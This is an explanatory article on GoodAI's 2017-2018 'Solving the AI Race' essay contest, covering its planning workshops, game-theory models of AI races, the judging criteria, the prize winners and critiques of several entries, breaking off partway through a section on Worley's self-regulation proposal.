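# GoodAI's "Solving the AI Race" contest, 2017 to 2018

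## How GoodAI came to set a prize question on the AI race

In 2018 GoodAI, an artificial intelligence company in Prague, held an essay contest called "Solving the AI Race". It offered $15,000 for proposals to reduce the dangers of an AI race, a competition to be first with transformative AI in which the competitors have a motive to cut back on safety. "Transformative AI" was GoodAI's term for any AI powerful enough to change society drastically, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people, or very strong specialised systems. GoodAI developed the question during 2017 with the help of two workshops, and changed it considerably. The accounts of both workshops come from their organisers.

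### The sponsor and its contests

In January 2014, Marek Rosa put $10 million of his own money into GoodAI. He had earned it through the success of his video game studio, Keen Software House, best known for *Space Engineers*. By 2017 GoodAI had about 20 researchers. On *Team, partners and supporters*, a web page for its contests, the company states its mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe.

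The contests began as part of that effort. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI* (2016), Rosa and Feyereisl proposed several ways to "speed up the search for general AI". One was an AI Roadmap Institute, which would collect different groups' research plans, translate them into shared terms and compare them. Another was a competition, with a prize in the millions of dollars, for a program that learns new skills by building on old ones. The paper does not mention safety.

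GoodAI, which founded the Institute, opened the General AI Challenge in February 2017, a series of prize contests with a fund of $5 million. The first round was a programming contest on the kind of gradual learning that Rosa and Feyereisl had described. Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that the round drew more than 500 registrants from 56 countries and 13 entries, but that no program solved all the test tasks. The jury named no winner, and four finalists shared $7,000. In the same post, Rosa announced a second round on "race avoidance", for which entrants would write proposals instead of code.

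### Why a race might make AI less safe

The organisers relied on a small mathematical model to support the claim that a race endangers safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed the model at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and presented it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team does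 not mind who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and with *n* teams this added risk comes to ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity grows and as more teams join. It rises with μ, which is high when skill matters much more than cutting corners.

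Knowledge changes the sum. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, which means that weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford some care. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again up to 1, and a leader with a rival close behind drops nearly all precautions. For μ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

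| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity brings the 33% down to 19% and the 42% down to 23%.

In the model, knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. When knowledge is private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When knowledge is public, even a strong leader takes big risks if another team is close, which happens more often than every team being weak. But with low enmity and a low μ, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

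The percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the model's assumption that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-state version. Total ignorance was still at least as safe as private knowledge. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only where a small lead almost settles the race. Otherwise, public knowledge was safer on balance, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart. In the paper's historical cases, both openness and secrecy intensified competition. Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, made the United States rush. In the missile race, the Americans wrongly believed they were far behind, and secrecy contributed to the build-up. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

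Openness about capabilities is therefore risky, and how risky depends on the kind of race. This is awkward for the organisers, who put great trust in transparency, as both workshops show.

### Prague, May 2017

The AI Roadmap Institute held the first workshop on 29 May 2017 at GoodAI's head office. Olga Afanasjeva, Marek Havrda and Martin Poliak attended from GoodAI, Jan Feyereisl from both GoodAI and the Institute, Martin Holec from Masaryk University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In their write-up, *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) asked how to keep general AI research from becoming a race in which researchers, developers and companies neglect safety in favour of fast deployment. At this stage, neglected safety was the only problem they considered, and they aimed to prevent the race itself.

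They used roadmaps, which are diagrams of possible futures, and drew them in two ways. One was a line of successive states of affairs running down the page, with the main actors, actions and risk factors grouped around each state. They used this form for the period before anyone has AGI. The other was a branching diagram in which each node is a state of the world and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. GoodAI had drawn its example of the branching kind before the workshop. It starts when a hypothetical first company, "C1", has built an AGI and must decide what to do with it, and traffic-light colours mark the good and bad outcomes.

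The most obvious difficulty in drawing the diagrams was timescale. A roadmap for the next few years differs greatly from one for the next century, and actors who expect AGI at different dates will behave differently. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested working with probabilities, such as a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance of it arriving in 15 to 400 years. They also worried that false alarms could erode trust between developers, safety researchers and investors, leading people to underestimate the danger when it was near. Viewpoint was another difficulty, because the race looks different to each actor and a roadmap drawn from one viewpoint can miss risks that another would reveal.

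In their work on the actors' dilemmas, they kept returning to cooperation. They wanted it to start where little is at stake, with joint training of talent or contacts between safety researchers and industry, and to build trust from there. They pointed to current safety problems, such as making AI systems interpretable, as common ground for developers who disagree about when AGI will come. Their most concrete idea was a kind of "AI safety helpline" that would give any developer free access to safety research without revealing who they were or what they were building.

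The helpline fits the Oxford model rather well because it spreads knowledge about safety without spreading knowledge about capability. Afanasjeva and colleagues knew of the problem this avoids, and cited Armstrong and colleagues' warning that some forms of cooperation that seem intuitive might make AI development less safe. But in the model, teams skimp on safety because it slows them down. A helpline would help only to the extent that it reduced the delay that precautions cause, and it would not change the behavior of a team that knows how to be careful but prefers to be first.

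### Tokyo, October 2017

GoodAI and the Institute held the second workshop on 13 October 2017 for a wider group of 14 people, at the office of Araya, a Japanese AI company. Rosa and Afanasjeva represented GoodAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned with his CSER colleague Shahar Avin, and Stephen Cave came from Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Jaan Tallinn attended for CSER and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Ryota Kanai, Ayako Fukui and Nicholas Guttenberg of Araya took part, as did Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Dwango AI Laboratory, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, Danit Gal of Peking University and Vlado Bužek of the Slovak Academy of Science. George Musser of *Scientific American* was the only journalist listed.

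Some participants questioned the meeting's premise that an AI race is a bad thing. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership listed these doubts in their report. Competition is natural, focuses effort and lifts up the best solutions, while actors who compromise too much may end up with something too diluted to matter. Alarm in the media could also bring needlessly strict regulation. The aim, then, should perhaps be to manage or guide the race rather than avoid it. They added that the title "AI Race Avoidance" was "likely to change", and the round opened in January 2018 as "Solving the AI Race".

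These doubts point to an omission in the Oxford model, though they do not refute it. The model fixes capabilities from the start, so rivalry can make work riskier but never better. Neither the model nor the Tokyo discussion can settle whether the benefits of real competition outweigh the lost safety.

The problem also grew. Governments and other stakeholders joined the list of possible racers, and the question now named two pitfalls:

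- developers and other key actors may neglect safety, or break agreements they have made, in order to be faster;
- a select few may keep the benefits of the technology, so that most people get no share in them.

Rosa and colleagues listed the pitfalls separately, but they are arguably connected. They wrote that it "needs to be okay to come second in the race", which in the Oxford model requires low enmity. A team that expects to share in a rival's success has less to gain by cutting corners, and at zero enmity it has no motive to do so. On this reading, a credible promise to share the benefits would itself be a safety measure. Making the promise credible is difficult, and one of the questions in the report's appendix was how to get a winner to honour earlier agreements.

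The harm from a race also depends on how it unfolds, and the participants considered two possibilities. In a winner-takes-all race, one actor holds an AGI monopoly and is years ahead of everyone else. Rosa and colleagues compared this with Great Britain, which by 1900 had turned a technological lead into an empire of about a quarter of the world's land and population. In a co-evolutionary race, many actors at a similar level advance step by step, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in early space exploration. Building an AGI from many narrow expert components, which they called the "Swiss Army Knife" path, would probably lead to a co-evolutionary race, because different actors could control different components.

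Since nobody knew which course was likelier, the participants' beliefs went down in pairs, each assumption with at least one counter-assumption. Some of the pairs were these:

| Assumption | Counter-assumption |
|---|---|
| The race in 2017 is for more capable narrow AI | It is already a race to AGI |
| In possibly 15 years, a widely recognised winner-takes-all race to self-improving AGI begins | Progress stays incremental, or limits on resources prevent an overwhelming win |
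| AGI will take a large, well-funded project | A few key insights could come from small groups |
| Limits on money and political leverage will keep AGI and its creators in check | AGI can make money on the stock market |
| Self-improvement brings steady or diminishing returns | Past a certain point it speeds up into an "intelligence explosion" |

The pairs let a contestant see which beliefs a proposal depended on. For example, a plan to monitor a handful of large laboratories would fail if small groups could build general AI on their own. The pairs predict very little, because they carry no probabilities.

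### Fifteen years, or fewer than ten

"Possibly 15 years" from 2017 would be about 2032, but people recognised a race sooner. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a narrative in the United States that a race with China is already under way. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) identifies "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

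It is much less clear whether this is the race that the Tokyo workshop's participants had in mind. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended both workshops, argued with Kristy Loke in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They say the race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Rendall and colleagues also think that China is not yet committed to racing to superintelligence. Analysts disagree about "winner takes all" too, since some expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. The organisers expected the recognition to come later than it did, and the rest of their assumption is still disputed. Their belief that AGI would take large, well-funded projects is better supported so far, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke put the leading companies' combined investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

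The worry about neglected safety has also held up. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage, who sat on the Challenge's advisory board while at Oxford, wrote that rivalry was already leading companies to cut corners.

### Objections to asking in public

A contest about an AI race implies that there is a race, or soon will be. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), who both took part in the Tokyo workshop, assessed the risks of this race narrative alongside those of an actual race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, dated a month after the workshop. The risks included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for other ways to frame AI development that would encourage collaboration. An actor who believes that others are racing has a reason to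 race, and its hurry then confirms the belief for everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the act of racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Rosa and colleagues had explained in the Tokyo report why the search should be public. They argued that openness builds trust by letting everyone learn about the subject, and that people from every discipline should be able to take part because the outcome affects everyone alive. They also argued that silence achieves nothing if a race is taking place, and that a positive public discussion can counter fearmongering, which they thought a poor motive in the long run.

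The argument about silence is the weakest of these because it depends on a condition the organisers did not accept. They assumed in 2017 that no winner-takes-all race had begun, so talk of one could do harm before it did any good. Later events give the objection more weight. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based largely on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, the year of the workshops, and describes how technology companies used those fears to argue against regulation. As an example of the damage, it reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

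It would be unfair to blame GoodAI for much of this. A $15,000 essay prize has far less influence than a government plan, and replacing "avoidance" with "solving" at least presented the race as a problem to work on rather than something to win. But the new title still took the race for granted, and it did not adopt the entirely different way of talking about AI development that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted.

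The other objection is that GoodAI was paying for ideas on how to make an AI race safe while its own mission was to build general AI "as fast as possible". Rosa and colleagues came close to conceding the point. They wrote that race dynamics may develop regardless of the actors' motives, and their first example was an actor who wants to develop transformative AI as fast as possible to help humanity, which is almost word for word GoodAI's mission. They also promised to be as transparent as they could about their own roadmaps and motivations.

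A developer has some standing to ask the question because it knows the pressures from the inside and can talk to other developers as a peer. A company that builds AI would also want light regulation whether or not that was good for safety, and warnings against overregulation recur in both workshop reports. Openness about motives lets outsiders allow for such a bias, but it doesn't restrain the company. The Tokyo report's list of things "we can do today" includes studying the race, building trust and avoiding fearmongering, but not slowing down GoodAI's own research.

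## How the contest was run, judged and decided

GoodAI first planned to open the contest in November 2017, and Rosa announced that date at the end of September. He repeated it on 2 November in *AI Race Avoidance* (2017), but later added a note to the post postponing the launch to February 2018. He wrote that GoodAI had started working with new partners and needed more time to finish the specifications. Rosa and colleagues added in their Tokyo report that the delay would let more partners, and the public, help with the design. The round opened on 18 January 2018, with entries due by 18 May and results in July.

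### What entrants could send in

On its main page for the round, *Solving the AI Race*, GoodAI invited five kinds of submission:

- policies or other strategies that people could act on straight away;
- answers to particular questions about the race;
- "meta-solutions", meaning better ways of approaching the problem;
- frameworks for analysing the race;
- aids to understanding it, such as roadmaps.

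Only the first kind of entry had to be something that anyone could carry out. Entrants could also send an economic analysis, a model of how the race might develop or an outline for a doctoral project that a university or company might sponsor. The judges would therefore have to compare entries as different as treaties and diagrams. The primary objective was to find a solution, or a set of solutions, that would reduce the risks of the race. Accepting such varied entries suited the secondary objectives, which Afanasjeva (2018) listed in *Solving the AI Race*, a set of conference slides from March, as starting a discussion, raising awareness and collecting as diverse a pool of ideas as possible.

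Individuals and teams could enter. They had to write in English and summarise their idea in at most two pages, with the option of attaching a longer text of any length. By GoodAI's count, the round drew 59 submissions and 194 registrations from 41 countries. That is about 30 submissions per 100 registrations, compared with fewer than 3 per 100 in the programming round.

All entrants gave GoodAI permission to publish their work online so that others could learn from it or build on it. In 2017 Afanasjeva and colleagues had promised that all proposals would become public under an open licence with their authors' names. GoodAI's results pages present only the six prize entries, so outsiders have very little to compare the winners with, although the company encouraged all participants to post their own submissions on its forum.

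### The panel

GoodAI's staff read all 59 entries and gave the judges an anonymised shortlist. GoodAI named five judges:

- Danit Gal of Keio University, who had attended the Tokyo workshop;
- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville;
- Virginia Dignum of the Delft University of Technology;
- Marek Rosa, GoodAI's chief executive;
- Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at Zeroth.ai, which invested in AI start-ups.

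When the round opened, Rosa listed an advisory board of 17 people in *Launch of "Solving the AI Race" round of the General AI Challenge* (2018) and wrote that some would help judge. The board included employees of Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and NVIDIA, but the only members who became judges were two academics, Dignum and Yampolskiy. Nobody on the panel came from a large technology company or a government, although most solutions to an AI race would need the consent of one or the other.

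Anonymity kept the judges from favouring well-known names, but it didn't guard against bias in the earlier shortlisting, which GoodAI did alone and which probably eliminated more entries. The company had an interest in the outcome because it was a developer wary of overregulation. There is no sign that its staff kept proposals for strict regulation off the shortlist, but nobody outside the company can rule this out, because GoodAI didn't say how long the shortlist was or why entries missed it.

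### Five criteria, and what they favour

The number of judging criteria grew from one to five as the contest went on. In the Tokyo report, Rosa and colleagues named only one criterion, how far an entry raised the chances of a positive future for humanity. By launch day, entries also had to be practical, as Danaylov (2018) reported in *GoodAI launches "Solving the AI Race" round of the General AI Challenge*. The judges eventually scored each entry from 0 to 3 on five criteria. They scored independently, to avoid influencing one another, and then met to count and discuss the results.

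An invented example shows how such a scheme works. Suppose that one entrant proposes a worldwide ban on AGI research, enforced by inspectors, and another proposes a modest framework, a standard form on which laboratories describe their safety precautions. A judge might score them like this:

| Criterion | What the judges asked | Worldwide ban | Modest framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | How much could it improve humanity's chances of a positive future? | 3 | 1 |
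| Feasibility | How practical is it to carry out? | 1 | 3 |
| Acceptance | How likely are the actors involved to accept it? | 0 | 3 |
| Integrity | How ethical is it? Ideally it disadvantages no actor and respects different values. | 1 | 2 |
| Novelty | Has anyone suggested it before? | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 10 |

The framework wins easily, though the judge thinks the ban would do far more good. This is partly because feasibility and acceptance overlap, so a ban that governments refuse to sign is also impractical and loses points twice for the same fault. It can also lose points on integrity, because any real restriction disadvantages whoever is ahead. The scale is also so short that a measure that would do a hundred times as much good as its rival can gain at most three points for that.

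This assumes that the five criteria counted equally. If impact counted double, the framework would still win by 11 to 9, and if it counted triple, the two would tie at 12. GoodAI published neither weights nor scores with the results, so it is impossible to tell how strongly the panel favoured proposals that are easy to adopt.

Some leaning of this kind is reasonable, because a proposal can't protect anyone unless it is adopted, and GoodAI had asked for strategies that people could act on at once. GoodAI's definition of acceptance is harder to defend. For a strategy, the judges were to estimate the chance that actors would publicly pledge to it. But a pledge is easy to make if the signatory expects to break it, and one of the two pitfalls in the contest question was that developers might ignore their agreements to move faster. For a framework, the judges only had to consider how easily people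 could adopt it, which is a much less demanding test.

### The business jury that never met

Afanasjeva and colleagues had planned to test acceptance differently. Under their 2017 plan, an expert jury would first award a prize to the entry with the most promise for preventing the rushed release of unsafe AI, preferably a strategy people could act on. Industry leaders would then review the experts' top ten and award a second, "business acceptance" prize. They could also pick a few other entries themselves, including possible breakthroughs that had scored badly on feasibility.

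GoodAI dropped the second stage and gave no reason in its launch or results announcements. Under the original plan, the proposals would have been shown to some of the people they would affect. Instead, the five judges in 2018, three of them academics, had to guess what such people would accept. Dropping the stage also removed a second chance for ambitious but impractical entries.

The business jury would have had its own bias, because companies in a race have reason to prefer proposals that demand little of them. Their approval would therefore have been weak evidence that a proposal would make anyone safer, but it would have been better than guesswork for judging whether developers would cooperate.

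### The winners

Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced the results on 18 July. Worley (2018), one of the winners, posted the full list on the forum LessWrong the next day:

| Prize | Winner | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Kesavan Athimoolam | *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race* |
| $3,000 | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* |
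| $3,000 | Ehrik Aldana | *A Theory of International AI Coordination* |
| $2,000 | David Klimek | *Framework for managing risks related to emergence of AI/AGI* |
| $2,000 | Gordon Worley | *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* |
| $2,000 | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | *The AI Engineers' Guild* |

GoodAI's page on the round and *Round results*, its overview of the whole Challenge, both mistakenly list Klimek twice, as a runner-up and as a $3,000 winner. That would make seven prizes totalling $18,000, but Rosa announced three of each kind, totalling $15,000. The biography under Klimek's name in the list of $3,000 winners is that of Denkenberger, a mechanical engineer at the University of Alaska Fairbanks who co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after a catastrophe. Denkenberger's joint entry with Turchin is directly above.

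GoodAI marked a PDF for each of the three entries by Athimoolam, by Klimek, and by Stuttard and Slabukho, but searches by title and author do not turn up the texts, so what these three of the six entries proposed cannot be checked. Athimoolam was a freelancer working on an AGI modelled on biology, and he believed that the deep learning of the time would not lead to AGI. Klimek was a business consultant with a computer science degree from Charles University in Prague. Stuttard was a Prague-based writer of screenplays, novels and video games who had studied archaeology. Slabukho was a student of science fiction writing.

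In the *Washington University Law Review* in 2025, Chinmayi Sharma also proposed organising AI engineers as a profession. They would need a licence to build commercial AI products and would police one another, which she thought would embolden them to refuse orders to build faster at the cost of safety. It is unknown whether Stuttard and Slabukho's guild would have had the power to license or police engineers.

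GoodAI had wanted to reach beyond the small community of AI safety researchers, and four of the eight prize winners came from outside it. The other four, who won two of the three top prizes, already had ties to that community. Turchin, Denkenberger and Worley all worked on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and Aldana had been a remote intern at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

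Their entries also loosely fit the pattern in the invented example. Turchin and Denkenberger classified possible measures, and Aldana offered a theory of when states cooperate, so both top entries with known contents were mainly tools for analysis. Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* proposed an institution and placed lower. But three entries are far too few to show that the criteria caused this ranking, especially without the scores.

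### A possible entry without a prize

GoodAI did not name the unsuccessful entrants in its results, but one paper from that autumn appears to be by one of them. *Solving the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2018) has the same title as the contest, and its subtitle repeats the phrase "potential pitfalls of competition" from the launch announcement. Schmidt also warns, almost in GoodAI's words, that key stakeholders may ignore or underestimate safety procedures. The manuscript is formatted for *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, the journal Yampolskiy had invited entrants to submit to. But Schmidt never mentions the contest, so the connection is a guess.

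Schmidt argued that a race could be catastrophic before anyone had built an AGI, whereas in the Oxford model disaster comes only from a badly built AI. Even a low but realistic chance that AGI would bring a decisive advantage is enough to draw in states, technology companies, investors and perhaps criminals as the technology gets closer. A nuclear power that expects a rival to succeed has a reason to act first, possibly with a pre-emptive strike. Schmidt concluded that governments should treat the risks of an AI race like those of nuclear war.

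He proposed an "AI Race Convention" between the major powers, with the large technology companies involved. The signatories would renounce an uncontrolled race, write safety rules into national and international law, and take measures against any state that stayed out. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor compliance, and a task force would be ready to shut down or contain a system that got out of control. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. In case of doubt, AGI development would stop until researchers knew how to control such a system and humanity had agreed on the values to give it.

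The nuclear comparison is weakest when it comes to inspections, because inspectors can follow uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and hide, whereas a research group in 2018 could work on AGI with ordinary computers. Schmidt saw that secret projects would be a problem and proposed a "Guardian AI" that would search large amounts of data for them and infiltrate them. An AI able to do that reliably would itself be powerful and need to be controlled, and Schmidt thought it highly doubtful that anyone could control a superintelligence. He also had little to offer a government that believed it was winning, beyond the point that every actor shares an interest in not losing.

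If Schmidt did enter, his proposal was similar to the invented ban. It would have had a large effect if it worked, but would have scored poorly on feasibility and acceptance. The industry leaders in the 2017 plan could have rescued such an idea, though they would have had little reason to choose a scheme that might shut down their research.

### The verdict

The organisers were not counting on a complete solution. Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the round could meet its goal without a "perfect" solution, by advancing work on the subject and interesting more people in AI safety. Rosa and colleagues hoped at least for a set of proposals that would bring them a few steps closer to a solution. The panel paid out all the prize money, but the judges concluded that no submission was a complete, robust solution to all the possible pitfalls of an AI race. That was a very high standard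 for an essay, and the judges did not say how close any entry came.

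## What three of the prize entries argued

Aldana, Worley, and the team of Turchin and Denkenberger all published their entries, though the published versions may differ from what the judges read. Aldana used a simple game-theory model to show why states race and what might stop them, and Worley did the same for companies. Turchin and Denkenberger asked what could protect the world from AI developers who stay outside any arrangement to stop the race.

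### Two states and an agreement

Aldana expected governments to eventually take control of AI development, either directly or by closely supervising friendly companies. He thought China and the United States would probably reach advanced AI first. In his theory, two such states each decide whether to cooperate with a coordination regime. This is his term for an agreement between states that sets, monitors and enforces AI safety standards. A state that defects runs its own project outside the regime, possibly in secret while pretending to comply.

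He calculated each state's payoff as expected benefit minus expected harm. Suppose that a state values a beneficial AI at *b*, expects a harmful one to cost it *h*, and would get a share *d* of the benefits under the regime. All probabilities are the state's own estimates. His formulas then reduce to three quantities, whose letters are unrelated to the *s* and *e* of the Oxford model:

- *r*, the state's net value from the regime: the chance that the regime produces a beneficial AI × *b* × *d*, minus the chance that it produces a harmful one × *h*;
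- *s*, the net value of the state's own project: the chance that the project produces a beneficial AI × *b*, minus the chance that it produces a harmful one × *h*;
- *e*, the harm the state expects from its rival's project: the chance that the rival produces a harmful AI × *h*.

A payoff matrix, a table of what a player gets for every combination of choices, then looks like this for either state:

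| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | *r* | *r* − *e* |
| State defects | *r* + *s* | *s* − *e* |

Different values produce different games. Aldana described four and gave a numerical example of each. These are the values for the first state:

| Aldana's name for the game | What happens in it | *r* | *s* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect, though both would gain if they cooperated | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2 |
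| Deadlock | Both defect, and both prefer this to cooperating | 3.125 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Chicken | Each wants to defect alone, but mutual defection is the worst result | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Stag Hunt | Each does best to cooperate, provided the other does too | 0.19 | −5 | 5.1 |

In the Deadlock example, both states put the benefit at 13 and the harm at 7. Each gives any solo project a 70% chance of a good result and a 30% chance of a bad one. The regime has slightly better odds, 75% to 25%, but each state would get only half the benefit. So *r* is 0.75 × 13 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 7 = 3.125, *s* is 0.7 × 13 − 0.3 × 7 = 7, and *e* is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. A state gets 10.125 by defecting alone, 4.9 if both defect, 3.125 if both cooperate and 1.025 by cooperating alone. Defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other state does. (Aldana's table gives the second state 1.25 for mutual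 cooperation, a misprint for 3.125.)

The regime compares poorly with a state's own project mainly because the benefit is halved. If each state could enjoy the full benefit of a shared AI, the regime would be worth 8 to it, more than its own project, although it would still gain by cheating in secret.

The Stag Hunt example has a more serious problem, which is that Aldana's formulas don't produce a Stag Hunt with the numbers he chose. If the rival cooperates, the first state gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting. If the rival defects, it gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. Cooperation is dominant for the first state, and the same is true for the second. In a real Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to defect should defect as well, which is why trust matters so much. The formulas can produce one only if *r* is below *s* and *s* is below zero. Aldana made the same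 mistake in his text when he called cooperation the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt, although his own ranking of the outcomes shows that it isn't.

The label matters because his advice depended on the game. For a Stag Hunt, he advised leaders to convince rivals of their own peaceful intent, for example by acknowledging the danger publicly and dramatically. But states with the payoffs in his example would not need convincing.

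Aldana's other main piece of advice, to make the public and elites more aware of the possible harm, still holds. If *h* rises in the Deadlock example and everything else stays the same, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma at about 12, a genuine Stag Hunt at about 30, and one in which cooperation is dominant at about 85. But between 12 and 30 the states still race, even though both would do better by cooperating. They have no reason to cooperate until they think the harm would be more than twice the benefit. Beyond that point, even mutual cooperation has a negative payoff, so both would be better off if nobody built the AI, which is not an option in his matrix.

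The matrix also leaves out enforcement. A defector collects *r* + *s* with no risk of punishment, even though the regime is supposed to monitor its members. Aldana recommended putting resources into enforcement in a Prisoner's Dilemma but did not add enforcement to the payoffs. He acknowledged other limits. A third state might join the race, and even the states involved could hardly quantify their hopes and fears. He also left out repeated decisions, imperfect information, and influences such as ideology and economic policy.

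Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, modelled a similar choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully, at a baseline pace, or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A careful country beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore improves a country's expected result by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, each will stay careful as long as it expects the other to do so.

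If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 25%, the gain is 2. With *c* = 3, a country gets 6 if both are careful and 5 if it accelerates alone. If its rival accelerates, it gets 3 by accelerating too and 1 by staying careful. This is the Stag Hunt that Aldana was looking for, and here the payoffs are positive.

The two models reach different conclusions because they disagree on whether a second reckless project adds danger. In the RAND model it doesn't, so a country whose rival is already racing may as well race too. In Aldana's, every project brings its own risk of disaster, so a sufficiently worried state holds back even if its rival doesn't. Aldana's assumption seems more natural if the main danger is a laboratory accident, since two careless laboratories can have more accidents than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if two accelerating countries created more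 risk than one.

They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation then becomes easier if AGI is probably a long way off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because each country can threaten to race later if the other cheats. The threat works only if the countries can detect cheating, so they conclude that the countries need ways to verify each other's conduct.

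### A fine for racing

Worley posted his entry as a preprint on 2 October 2018, and a revision with an unchanged abstract on 8 November. The October version describes two companies that must each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI, for a market worth $4 trillion. A company that gets there first takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion, while the loser is left with a loss of $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and make $1 trillion each. They could agree to tie and use the time for safety work, but each could also pretend to agree and race in secret. In trillions of dollars, the profits are:

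| | Company B races | Company B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Company A races | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: −1 |
| Company A cooperates | A: −1, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If company B cooperates, company A makes $3 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by cooperating. If B races, A makes $1 trillion by racing and loses $1 trillion by cooperating. Racing is the dominant strategy because it is worth $2 trillion more in both cases. A company would prefer to cooperate only if the penalty for racing were above $2 trillion.

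Worley proposed that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) should impose this penalty. An SRO is a non-governmental body through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members, as the American Medical Association does for doctors. His SRO could inspect companies to show each that the others were cooperating, write financial penalties into contracts and organise public disapproval of companies that raced. It could also have members share their discoveries and require them to shut down any AGI they had built in breach of the rules. He thought the SRO would need to combine several of these measures to exceed the $2 trillion threshold, in case one failed.

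Worley's $2 trillion figure assumes that the SRO catches every company that cheats. If it catches only half of them, a cheating company would pay half the fine on average, so the fine would have to exceed $4 trillion to deter cheating. That is more than the winner's profit, and the SRO would have to collect it from a company that had just acquired the most powerful technology in the world.

Shutdown looks more promising on the same numbers. A company that races against a cooperating rival and then has to switch off its AGI loses its $1 trillion investment and earns nothing. Even without a fine, racing is no longer worthwhile once the chance of shutdown passes 50%. But inspectors would still have to find most secret projects in time, and someone would need the power to shut them down.

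The companies in the matrix also have little reason to set up an SRO. They make $1 trillion each whether both race or both cooperate, so they lose nothing if both race. The harm falls on the rest of humanity, and Worley represented this harm in another matrix by giving any race a value of minus infinity. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, the players would gain from binding themselves to cooperate. Some of his examples suggest a different motive, since advertisers and online businesses adopted voluntary standards partly to keep governments from regulating them. AGI developers might do the same under threat of legislation, but they would then want rules just strict enough to remove that threat.

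Worley gave several reasons against an SRO himself:

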